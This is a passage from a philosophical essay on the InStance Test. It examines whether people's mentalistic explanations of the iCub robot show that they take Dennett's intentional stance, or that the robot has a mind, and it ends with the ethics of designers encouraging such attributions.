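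This shows that attribution is a lasting state of the observer, but the state need not be belief. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) distinguish between believing something and accepting it, which means deciding to treat it as true for the purpose of reasoning or action. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and plan the whole case on that basis, while privately doubting it. Acceptance persists when nobody is speaking and guides what a person expects, which seems to be all the intentional stance needs.

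The reply works less well for the attribution question. A participant can play along with a fiction and still take the intentional stance, as viewers do when they expect Donald Duck to set a trap for the chipmunks. But a participant who picks the funnier caption and thinks no more about it has not taken the stance in any useful sense. Both may put the slider in the same place, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether they go on to use the desire they ascribed to the robot.

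### Beliefs without rationality

Datteri's objection concerns the first step of Dennett's recipe, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent.

1. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward iCub ascribes beliefs and desires to it and also expects it to act rationally on them.
2. People can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally on them.
3. The InStance Test shows at most whether people ascribe mental states.
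4. Therefore a high InStance score does not show that someone has taken the intentional stance.

Datteri supports the second premise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. When its battery light comes on, an observer credits the robot with the beliefs that its battery is low and that the docking station is in the kitchen, and with the desire to recharge. To predict what the robot will do, the observer also needs a rule for how these states lead to action, and Datteri shows that several rules are possible.

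| What the observer assumes | What the observer expects |
|---|---|
| The robot does whatever is most rational, given its beliefs and desires | It heads for the kitchen |
| The robot does whatever is least rational | It does something that defeats its own desire, such as driving away from the kitchen |
| If the robot wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns toward that room | It turns toward the kitchen |
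| Under certain conditions, the robot turns in a full circle and stops | It turns in a circle and stops when those conditions hold |

Only the first assumption belongs to the intentional stance. The third gives the same prediction here, but an observer can apply it without any idea of what is rational, just as people can predict that a kettle will switch off when the water boils. A law-like rule can also describe bad reasoning. Suppose the robot believes that today is laundry day and that every Friday is laundry day, and a rule makes it conclude that today is Friday. That is a fallacy, because there may be other laundry days, but an observer who knows the rule will predict the mistake.

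The assumptions lead to different predictions when circumstances change. If the robot detects a bin blocking the docking station, an observer who expects rational behaviour will expect it to look for a way round or save its power. An observer who relies on the turning rule will still expect it to head for the kitchen. The difference can matter for safety. Datteri describes a pedestrian who thinks an approaching driverless car wants to avoid hurting people. The pedestrian's decision to keep walking also depends on whether they expect the car to act sensibly on that desire.

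Datteri suggests that people who combine beliefs and desires with law-like rules are taking a "mentalistic design stance", which Dennett does not explicitly discuss. It differs from the intentional stance because they don't assume that the system is rational, and from the design stance as Dennett described it because they ascribe beliefs and desires to the system. Datteri thinks ordinary people may well take this stance toward robots, because they know that engineers designed robots to behave in regular ways but may also suppose that robots represent goals. Whether people actually take it is an open empirical question.

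People can also expect rational behaviour without ascribing a mind. The psychologist John Anderson developed "rational analysis", in which researchers work out a system's goal, environment and computational limits, then predict the behaviour that would best achieve the goal. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm but doesn't desire warmth. Someone could likewise expect iCub to reach for a cup by the shortest route because its engineers optimized its movements. This person might score near zero on the InStance Test despite expecting the robot to behave rationally.

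One of two replies to Datteri is that beliefs and desires cannot be completely independent of rationality. If the vacuum cleaner drove away from its docking station every time its battery ran low, nobody would keep saying that it wanted to recharge. They would say that it was afraid of the docking station or, more likely, that it was broken. This counts against the idea that people could expect a robot always to do the least rational thing and still ascribe the same desires to it.

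The reply doesn't account for occasional irrationality. Páez, drawing on Nichols and Stich, gives the example of a man who does something he knows is bad for him. People explain this by his desire to do it, even though the desire makes little sense. The reply doesn't account for the law-like turning rule either, because the rule produces sensible behaviour and so gives the observer no reason to stop ascribing the desire. Datteri needs only one such case to show that ascribing mental states doesn't require assuming rationality.

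The other reply is that some of the mentalistic sentences already relate means to ends. "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" describes both an aim and a sensible way to achieve it. The pictures support this reading because iCub leans over while its opponent is looking away and then returns to its place. A cheat would choose that moment, but a robot would lose its balance then only by coincidence. A participant who chooses the mentalistic sentence for this reason sees the movement as rational.

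But not every sentence has this structure. In another story, iCub looks at a ball in different positions on a table that also holds a cube and a pyramid, and the mentalistic sentence is "iCub likes round objects". Liking something doesn't imply any particular action. In a third story, iCub looks at three coins it has received, and the mentalistic sentence is that it "thinks it deserves more", but looking at the coins won't get it more. The reply therefore works only for some stories, and an average over all 34 doesn't show how far a participant sees iCub as rational. Even in the card story, participants judge a single completed action, and choosing "trying to cheat" doesn't commit them to any view of how sensibly iCub will behave in the next round.

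Dennett's refusal to define rationality is a further problem, for his own account as much as for the test. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he wrote, in a passage that Datteri quotes. Without a definition, an observer can make almost any action look rational afterward by adding a belief. If the vacuum cleaner drives away from the kitchen, for example, an observer can say that it believes there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. Researchers who want to test whether people assume rationality therefore need a narrow definition of it, which Dennett did not give.

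### Infants and the shortest path

Datteri finds such a definition in an experiment with infants, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). In this experiment, being rational means taking the shortest path to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Datteri describes the experiment as follows.

1. One group of infants repeatedly watched a ball travel from one point to another by a curved path around an obstacle.
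2. A second group watched the ball take the same curved path, but with the obstacle behind its starting point, where it blocked nothing.
3. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the infants the ball taking either the curved path or a straight one.

After the obstacle was removed, the infants who had seen the ball go round it were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight. If they had learned only how the ball moves, the straight path should have surprised them more, because it was new. They seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal efficiently, and therefore to go straight.

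Datteri says that this experiment tests both halves of the intentional stance, ascribing mental states and assuming rationality. Later work by the team that ran the experiment counts against this. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes the infants' way of interpreting action as "purely teleological" and "nonmentalistic". In its example of the chicken that crossed the road, "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a goal, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) also describes young infants' reasoning about goals as teleological.

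An infant watching the ball needs to consider only the goal, the obstacle and the shortest path, all of which are visible, and doesn't need to think about what the ball believes. The experiment is therefore a good model for the half of the stance that the InStance Test neglects, but researchers would also need to test whether people ascribe beliefs.

### Tracking a hand and trying to cheat

Datteri also doubts that the two sentences in each story are true alternatives.

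1. A choice between two descriptions separates the intentional stance from the design stance only if each description belongs to one stance and not the other.
2. "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" may imply that iCub has an inner representation of her hand, which changes as the hand moves.
3. "iCub was trying to cheat" may describe a mechanism, because a mental process can also be a mechanism.
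4. Therefore participants who choose the first sentence may still be ascribing a mental state, and those who choose the second may still see iCub as a machine.

Other mechanistic sentences are open to the same doubt. The test pairs "iCub likes round objects" with "iCub categorises objects by their shape", and iCub thinking it deserves more coins with "iCub is counting". But psychologists study both categorizing and counting as mental abilities. Datteri mentions the philosophy graduates' ratings of the draft sentences as a point in the test's favour, but the graduates gave the mechanistic sentences middling scores, which fits his objection fairly well.

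Larghi and Datteri (2023), in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, propose that people sometimes take a "folk-cognitivist" stance, explaining a machine by its inner representations and the modules that process them. In their example, John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John could say that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. He could also say that it recorded his voice, one part of the system converted the recording into the wrong text, and another part then searched for the wrong song. The second explanation mentions no beliefs or desires, but it is still mentalistic in the way that much of cognitive science is, because it relies on states that represent something.

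Larghi and Datteri acknowledge that someone might call this the design stance under another name, but they reply that on Dennett's account only the intentional stance ascribes states that are about something. In a later conference abstract, *Mentalistic stances towards robots* (2024), they cite children's explanations of robots as evidence that people do explain machines in this way. Larghi (2025) observes in *Rethinking the design stance* that robot researchers have typically treated the design stance as non-mentalistic.

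The test's defenders can reply that the design stance has always allowed for representations. Any chess program, for example, must keep a record of where the pieces are. That record is about the board, but someone who predicts the computer's move by following its program has not taken the intentional stance, because they never ask which move would be best. On this view, the stances differ in how an observer reaches a prediction. A participant who says that iCub tracked a hand can still be taking the design stance, even if tracking requires an inner representation.

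This seems the right reading of Dennett. But if expecting rational action is what sets the intentional stance apart, then ascribing a mental state is not enough to show that someone has adopted it, as Datteri argued about the vacuum cleaner. A defender of the test could instead say that ascribing mental states is enough, but would then have to explain why "tracked", "categorises" and "is counting" don't ascribe any, so it is hard to answer both objections at once.

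How much this matters in practice depends on how participants understand the sentences. Most people probably hear a clear difference between tracking a hand and understanding what a girl wants, even if a philosopher of mind might not. The answers tend toward the two ends of the slider, but this doesn't show that people see the sentences as opposites, because a single slider doesn't let them move toward one sentence without moving away from the other. Someone who thinks both sentences are true and someone who thinks both are false should each leave it near the middle.

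Researchers could check whether the two sentences are real alternatives by having people rate each on its own scale. If they are, people who rate one highly should rate the other low. If the two ratings are unrelated, or rise together, people regard the sentences as compatible and the InStance score combines two separate judgements.

### Explaining photographs and predicting actions

Thellman and Ziemke think the central question for research on robots is how useful the intentional stance is for predicting robots' behavior. Their focus on prediction suggests a fourth objection.

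1. The intentional stance is a method for predicting what something will do.
2. People who take the InStance Test choose explanations for actions that iCub has already completed in staged photographs.
3. Someone can find a mental explanation plausible afterward without using mental states to predict anything.
4. Therefore the InStance score doesn't show whether people use the stance as Dennett described it.

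Datteri explains how an observer can use beliefs and desires to explain a robot's actions without using them to predict what it will do. An observer who explains an action already knows what happened and can look for beliefs and desires that would make it rational. To predict an action, the observer has to work out from the situation what the robot ought to believe and want, and then infer what it will do. Reasoning backward from a known action is much easier, as Dennett's lectern example illustrates.

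The photographs make the problem worse because the researchers posed iCub for them and digitally edited the pictures in ten of the stories. The robot in the card story was not playing to win, so nothing it did later could show that one explanation was better than the other, whereas later behavior can show that a prediction was wrong.

The test's defenders can reply that Dennett often presented the stance as a way of explaining behaviour as well as predicting it, and that Marchesi and colleagues define it in both ways. Explanations also affect what people predict. A participant who thinks iCub was trying to cheat should expect it to lean over again when its opponent next looks away, while one who thinks it lost its balance should expect it to wobble whether or not anyone is watching. The group could therefore keep its stories and add a question about what iCub will do next.

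That would be an improvement, but it requires another question. The objection is therefore sound, since the existing answers don't show whether participants inferred these consequences.

Thellman and Ziemke say a better study must measure what people predict and be able to show that those predictions come from particular mental states people have ascribed to the robot. They recommend the false-belief task, because when a robot's belief is true, a prediction based on it usually matches one based on the facts alone. They also suggest recording where people look before a robot acts. One team found in 2013 that people looked at the goal of a robot's action before the robot reached it, but such glances can be hard to distinguish from ordinary looking.

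Predictions of this kind would also measure how well the stance works, which the InStance Test does not. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with one robot that detects objects through walls, another that cannot see through glass and a third with roughly human senses. A pedestrian could take the intentional stance toward all three and still predict their behaviour badly, because it is hard to keep track of what each one knows. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and then adjust for the robot. In 2020 they studied how people judge what robots perceive, and Datteri counts this among the few studies of how people predict robots' behaviour. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) extended the subject to a robot's beliefs about people.

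### A ball, two boxes and a barrier

An experiment with iCub could test for beliefs and rationality together by combining the false-belief task with the infants' shortest path.

1. Participants watch iCub fetch a ball several times from one of two closed boxes. It always sees the ball go in. A low barrier stands in front of the boxes, and its arm curves over the barrier each time.
2. On the next trial, iCub watches someone put the ball in the left box. A screen then blocks its view while the experimenter moves the ball to the right box and takes the barrier away.
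3. The experimenter removes the screen. iCub can now see that the barrier has gone, but not that the ball has moved.
4. Before iCub moves, participants predict which box it will reach for and which path its arm will take.

Their predictions would show what they assume about the robot.

| | Straight path | Curved path, as before |
|---|---|---|
| Left box, where iCub last saw the ball | iCub acts efficiently on a false belief | iCub has a false belief but moves by a fixed rule |
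| Right box, where the ball is | iCub acts efficiently, but the participant ignores what it has seen | The participant relies on the ball's position and iCub's usual movement |

The intentional stance leads to the prediction in the top left. Someone taking Datteri's mentalistic design stance could make the one in the top right. On other trials, iCub should watch the ball move, so that the experimenters can identify participants who always name the first box. They should also control iCub with a program and show participants that nobody is operating it, to keep them from predicting what a hidden person would do.

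An engineer could reach the top-left prediction from the design stance by assuming that iCub stores the ball's last recorded position and computes a short path to it. A new situation would help distinguish the two stances. Suppose someone tells iCub that the ball is now in the right box, although participants have never seen it respond to speech. An observer who thinks in terms of beliefs can easily predict that iCub will look for the ball there, because being told something is another way of coming to believe it. An observer who knows only how iCub's cameras guide its arm has to guess. No set of predictions could completely rule out that participants were using a very detailed model of the software, so they should also explain their answers in their own words.

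iCub could then surprise half of the participants by curving its arm over the empty space where the barrier had been. Those who assume rationality should look for a missing belief, perhaps that iCub hasn't noticed that the barrier is gone. Those who rely on a rule need only say that this is how its arm moves.

Participants would take the InStance Test on a different day from the prediction task, so that its sentences did not influence their predictions. With about 97 people in each half, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 60 per cent of the higher-scoring half and 40 per cent of the lower-scoring half predicted that iCub would reach for the box where it last saw the ball. That difference would be good evidence that the InStance score reflects a readiness to use beliefs in prediction. If high scorers also predicted the straight path more often, the score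 would be related to the assumption of rationality too, even though none of the 34 stories was designed to measure it.

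## What attributions of mind to iCub show about its having one

If people could predict where iCub will reach by working out what it believes, they might be tempted to conclude that it has beliefs. Someone might draw the same conclusion from the existing InStance scores.

1. People explain iCub's behaviour by its beliefs and desires.
2. Anything that people properly explain by beliefs and desires has beliefs and desires.
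3. Therefore iCub has beliefs and desires.

People sometimes explain iCub's behavior by beliefs and desires, at least when they have to choose between two sentences, although overall they lean toward mechanistic explanations. This supports the claim that iCub has a mind only if the explanations are proper ones, and people use mental terms very freely. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the movements as the actions of living beings, and many told a story of bullying and escape, but their descriptions don't show that the shapes had minds. Philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation by beliefs and desires a proper one.

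### Dennett's criterion for having beliefs

In "True Believers", Dennett argued that a believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He expected any system this predictable to be complicated inside, but he held that its predictability, not its complexity, makes it a believer.

Dennett imagined Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the path of every particle on Earth, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen after a woman answers her telephone. The Earthling hears her ask her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine, and predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an immense calculation, and cannot understand how the Earthling managed without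 one. Dennett concluded that a Martian who knew only the physics would miss a real pattern in human behaviour that holds whichever route the car takes.

The predictions must also be rich, and those about a thermostat are not. Someone could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants to warm it. But the same device, attached to a different sensor, could control the depth of water in a tank, so very little ties its "belief" to temperature. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit everything it does, though Dennett saw no sharp line between the thermostat and a person.

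Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what kind of reality he meant. His illustration was a set of pictures made of black and white dots, with the same stripes in each but different numbers of dots in the wrong colour. A picture contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every dot. Listing 900 dots takes 900 bits. If a proportion p of them are wrong, someone can instead describe the stripes, which takes very little space, and then list the errors, which takes about

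900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, recording the errors takes about 73 bits. With 25 per cent wrong it takes about 730, so describing the stripes still saves some space. With 50 per cent wrong it takes all 900, and no pattern is left. An observer who ascribes beliefs is like someone who describes only the stripes. The description is short and sometimes wrong, but it is more accurate than guessing if the pattern is there.

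Dennett called this position mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking it apart, but statements about where it is can be true or false, and we can use the true ones to predict when the chair will tip over.

### Whether iCub met the criterion

The experiments with iCub do not show that the robot meets even this generous criterion, because they measured how willing people were to explain its behavior by mental states, not how well they could predict it by doing so. People may explain something by mental states without predicting it any better, as when a whole village agrees that a volcano is angry but still can't predict its eruptions any better.

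Dennett's criterion is whether the intentional stance would succeed if tried, so the missing measurements don't show that iCub lacks beliefs. But the way the researchers produced its behaviour gives good reason to expect that the stance would often fail.

In the basic gaze-cueing task, an observer who knows where the next letter will appear, and who thinks iCub wants to point it out, will predict that the robot turns toward that screen. This prediction will be right on half of the trials, no better than chance. In the version with misleading gazes, it will be right on only a quarter. The observer could instead decide that iCub wants to mislead people and be right on three quarters, but only by choosing a desire to fit proportions they already knew, as with Dennett's lectern.

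In the film sessions, iCub's gasp at the climax ran on a timer. Someone who thought iCub was following the film might have predicted the gasp, but it would have come even if the researchers had shown the wrong clip or switched off the screen. In those cases, anyone reasoning from what iCub could see would have been wrong.

The intentional stance would have predicted iCub's behavior well during the greeting before the films, but only because a hidden experimenter was controlling the robot. The behavior followed a real pattern, which came from the experimenter's beliefs about the conversation, and iCub was closer to a loudspeaker. The InStance stories are staged, so they contain no behavior to predict.

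An iCub that located objects, remembered where they were and planned its own reaches might still satisfy Dennett's criterion over a modest range of tasks. To find out, researchers would have to put it in many new situations and compare what it did with predictions made by attributing beliefs to it.

### Searle's distinction and other realist views

The philosopher John Searle would have denied that iCub has beliefs even if the intentional stance predicted its behavior perfectly. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared saying that he was thirsty with saying that his lawn was thirsty. A thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality, a mental state that is about something regardless of how anyone describes it. Calling a dry lawn thirsty is a figure of speech, since the lawn has only as-if intentionality, meaning that it behaves in some respects as if it wanted water.

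Searle argued that people who drop the distinction between having a mind and behaving as if one had a mind will have to find minds everywhere. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and choosing the easiest path. Dennett has a good answer to this example: we can already predict the water's path from the slope, so ascribing a desire to it adds nothing. This answer rules out minds in water and lecterns, but it doesn't show that something has a mind whenever it is useful to describe it as if it did.

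The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke challenged the same point in 1983 with the example of a Martian marionette. It has a human body but no brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using an enormous stored list to look up what a typical person would do in each situation. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the marionette's behaviour as well as anyone else's. Peacocke thought the marionette obviously has no beliefs, since nothing resembling thought produces its behaviour. A defender of Dennett can reply that no such list could exist, because it would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, or can accept that the marionette and its computer together have beliefs.

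*Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) calls the view behind such examples strong realism, which holds that beliefs are internal states that cause actions. Like Dennett, the paper finds no sufficient reason to accept this view. It also disputes the common assumption that everyday talk about beliefs commits people to strong realism.

To find out whether iCub has a mind, a strong realist would examine its software. In the film sessions, the software used camera images to estimate where the participant's face was, and used that estimate to direct the robot's eyes. The estimate is an internal state that carries information about the face and causes a movement, so a strong realist might accept it as a very simple relative of a belief. No similar state caused the robot's display of awe at the animals. Searle would reject even the face estimate as a relative of a belief, because he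 held that running a program can never by itself give a machine intrinsic intentionality.

The dispute between Dennett and realists remains open, but on either view, people's use of mental explanations for iCub's behavior doesn't show that it has a mind. Dennett would look at how well the intentional stance predicts that behavior, and a realist would look at what goes on inside the robot, but an InStance score measures only which explanations people prefer.

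### Belief and conscious experience

Someone can say that iCub wants the ball without claiming that wanting feels like anything to iCub. People seem to distinguish between having mental states and feeling them. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare characters that included a baby, a frog, God and a robot. The ratings fell along two dimensions, agency (such as memory and self-control) and experience (such as hunger and fear). The robot scored moderately on agency and low on experience.

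Most of the InStance sentences quoted in the group's papers describe what iCub wants, thinks or understands. A few come closer to describing feelings, such as the one about being fascinated by tools, but participants only judged how plausible it was compared with a sentence about grasping the closest object. The scores are therefore not direct evidence of whether people think iCub is conscious, much less of whether it is.

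Searle held that a real mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious. On his view, evidence that iCub could not be conscious would also be evidence that it has no beliefs. That evidence would have to be about the robot, though, rather than the people looking at it.

### The intentional stance as a Turing test

Marchesi and colleagues do not claim that iCub has a mind, and they hold that people can adopt the intentional stance toward it even if it doesn't. But in the same paper, they call adopting the stance "some form of the Turing test" when explaining why the question matters for artificial intelligence.

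Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Readers who know this may take a high InStance score as a step toward showing that iCub thinks.

Comparing the InStance Test to Turing's test is misleading. In Turing's test, the machine must handle whatever its human judge asks. People who take the InStance Test know they are looking at a robot and cannot ask it anything. Even in the group's nonverbal Turing test, which is closer to the original, the researchers asked participants who was controlling the robot, not what it believed.

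InStance scores also change when the robot stays the same. Psychotherapists scored higher than roboticists for the same photographs, and students' scores rose after a lecture that revealed the hidden operator. If the scores measured iCub's mind, that rise would mean the robot gained more of a mind when the students saw a person controlling it. The comparison with Turing makes sense only if the test is whether people will treat a machine as though it had a mind, which is consistent with the researchers' more careful statement.

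### Asking whether people think robot minds are real

Datteri (2025) argues that researchers should directly study whether people believe the mental states they ascribe to robots are real. Most have set this question aside. Thellman and Ziemke note that nobody has found evidence that this belief affects people's predictions, but Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a reason to study the question.

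People who choose the same sentence may hold very different views. Datteri distinguishes several, which the card story can illustrate.

| View | What someone who says "iCub was trying to cheat" thinks |
|---|---|
| Realism | iCub really was trying to cheat |
| Eliminativism | iCub has no such mental state, and the sentence is not literally true |
| Reductionism | iCub was in some electronic or computational state that makes the sentence a reasonable thing to say |
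| Fictionalism | iCub was trying to cheat in the story that the pictures tell |
| Agnosticism | The person has no belief either way about iCub's mind |
| Instrumentalism | The person decides to assume that iCub was trying to cheat, in order to explain or predict what it does |

A person can hold some of these views together, for example by being a fictionalist about the story and an eliminativist about the machine. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision about what to assume, whereas the other views depend on which beliefs a person has or lacks.

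Datteri expects these differences to affect how people deal with robots. Someone who is a realist about other people's minds and a reductionist about iCub's will see the two as very different, even while describing both in the same words. That could influence how humanlike the robot seems and how harshly the person judges its actions.

Datteri warns that people's answers to direct questions are an unreliable guide to what they believe. People can use "believes" as loosely when answering a philosophical question as they do elsewhere. A questionnaire could reduce this problem by offering the rows of the table as separate options and asking the same questions about a person, a thermostat and a cartoon character. Respondents who answer that the cartoon character really has beliefs have probably misunderstood the questions.

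The answers would help researchers interpret InStance scores. If most participants were fictionalists, the claim that people explain iCub's behavior by its beliefs would be true only of the iCub in the story. If most were realists, they would be expressing an opinion about the actual robot, but they could be wrong, as people once were about the position of the Earth.

### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, offer a theory close to fictionalism. They argue that people can chat with a robot while knowing it is a machine because they treat it as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a puppet.

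People distinguish three things in a depiction. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and, in the viewer's imagination, the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. On this theory, iCub is likewise an assembly of motors and plastic, a figure with a face and hands, and a childlike character. People mean the character when they say that iCub wants the ball, and the machine when they say that it needs charging. Unlike the biblical David, the robot's character is imagined as present in the room, so people can talk to it.

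Clark and Fischer describe a Danish woman, Beth, who took a glass of water from a robot called Smooth and returned its "Cheers!" A moment later she spoke to her friends in Danish in front of it, although it had spoken only English. That would have been rude to a human waiter. The share of people who respond to a robot also varies. Robovie got a response from 97 per cent of the young people it greeted in one study, Smooth from 78 per cent of people in a concert hall lobby, and a robotic wheelchair from 40 per cent in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer argue that an automatic social response would not vary so much.

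Proponents of the depiction theory also cite the answers of 90 participants, aged 9 to 15, who spent 15 minutes with the robot Robovie. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings, but 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. On the depiction theory, the participants were thinking of the character Robovie depicts when they answered about feelings and of the machine when they answered about selling. But people buy and sell dogs without doubting that dogs have feelings, so the two answers are compatible without the theory.

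If the theory is right, anyone who makes the argument for iCub's beliefs confuses a character with the thing that depicts it. Hamlet believes that his uncle murdered his father, but that does not mean the actor playing him believes the same about his own uncle.

In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) object that the distinction disappears once a robot is in front of someone. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor and still run from it. In one experiment, researchers told people to switch off a robotic cat, which would wipe its memory. The cat pleaded with them, and some apologised or explained that they had no choice. In another, people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

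Clark and Fischer (2023) point out in *On depicting social agents*, their answer to the replies, that fiction produces real emotions too. Clark admits to shouting warnings at characters in crime films on television. An apology to a robotic cat could be the same kind of reaction. The line experiment is harder to explain this way, since people don't usually revise their judgement to suit a fictional character. But the participants may have assumed that a machine measures accurately, which would be the design stance.

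In another reply, Ziemke and Thellman find the theory needlessly complicated. A pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen her is ascribing a mental state to the car, but the car doesn't obviously depict any character. Clark and Fischer answer that this isn't a social interaction, because she and the car are only predicting each other, not communicating. This answers the objection by limiting the theory to social interactions, but much of the research on iCub concerns people who only look at the robot.

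Veit and Browning suggest that the theory fits with Dennett's stances. Clark and Fischer partly agree, applying the intentional stance to the character and the design stance to the physical robot. But they add that people must also work out which mental states the robot's makers meant them to ascribe. Dennett's observer of a mouse doesn't have to do this.

In the reply most relevant to iCub's mind, *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish what robots are from what people take them to be. They think present social robots are little more than depictions, yet people often treat them as agents with abilities they lack. They add that later robots may act for themselves, and that people may then underestimate them. If so, neither a high nor a low InStance score would be a reliable guide to whether a robot has a mind.

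### Should designers invite the stance?

People who work on social robots disagree about whether to encourage mental explanations of the robots' behavior. Veit and Browning see benefits, especially for companion robots, which are meant to be treated as social partners. Ziemke and Thellman report in their research review that attributing mental states to robots can make them easier to predict and trust.

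Greater trust in a robot is good only if it is warranted. Malle and Zhao accuse designers of exploiting human psychology and luring people into dangerously overestimating what robots can do. Britta Wrede, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and Sören Krach cite research in which people who saw a robot as more humanlike understood its errors less well and worked with it less successfully. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the intentional stance can hinder people when a robot malfunctions. Wrede and her colleagues propose that deliberate failures might teach users how a robot works.

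The psychiatrist Kai Vogeley worries about people's attachment to artificial agents. He thinks people need some rapport with an artificial partner to deal with it effectively, but have to keep the relationship in check more as it becomes closer. He compares this with psychotherapy, where the therapist must form a bond with the patient and still keep a professional distance. He wants someone to monitor people's relationships with artificial agents, as supervisors do for therapists, and thinks people need reminding that their partner is artificial.

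Reminding people that a robot is a machine may not stop them from becoming attached to it. Clark and Fischer describe an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, in which three quarters of the posts used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". Some of the same owners wrote that they cared about Aibo as a friend or thought of it as family, even though they knew it was a machine.

Inviting the stance can also obscure who is responsible when a robot does harm. Clark and Fischer compare robots with employees. If a bakery assistant cheats a customer, the customer blames the assistant but holds the bakery legally responsible. If the robot Asimo dents someone's car, the car's owner should likewise seek damages from the people behind Asimo. But while the assistant deserves some blame for choosing to cheat, a robot that only follows a script deserves none, and blaming it may let its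 makers escape blame. Hidden controls make this worse by concealing who is behind the robot.

People can misdirect forgiveness too. Eng and colleagues cite a study at a hotel staffed entirely by robots, where guests were more forgiving of poor service when a robot seemed more capable of feeling. A hotel could therefore reduce complaints by making its robots seem more able to feel instead of making them work better.

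Dennett's criterion suggests that designers should invite the intentional stance only where it leads to true predictions. A robot that turns its head toward whatever its cameras are tracking gives people an accurate idea of what it can detect. But a care robot that winces on a timer while a patient describes a pain misleads the patient, who may reasonably expect it to tell a nurse even if nobody has programmed it to do that.
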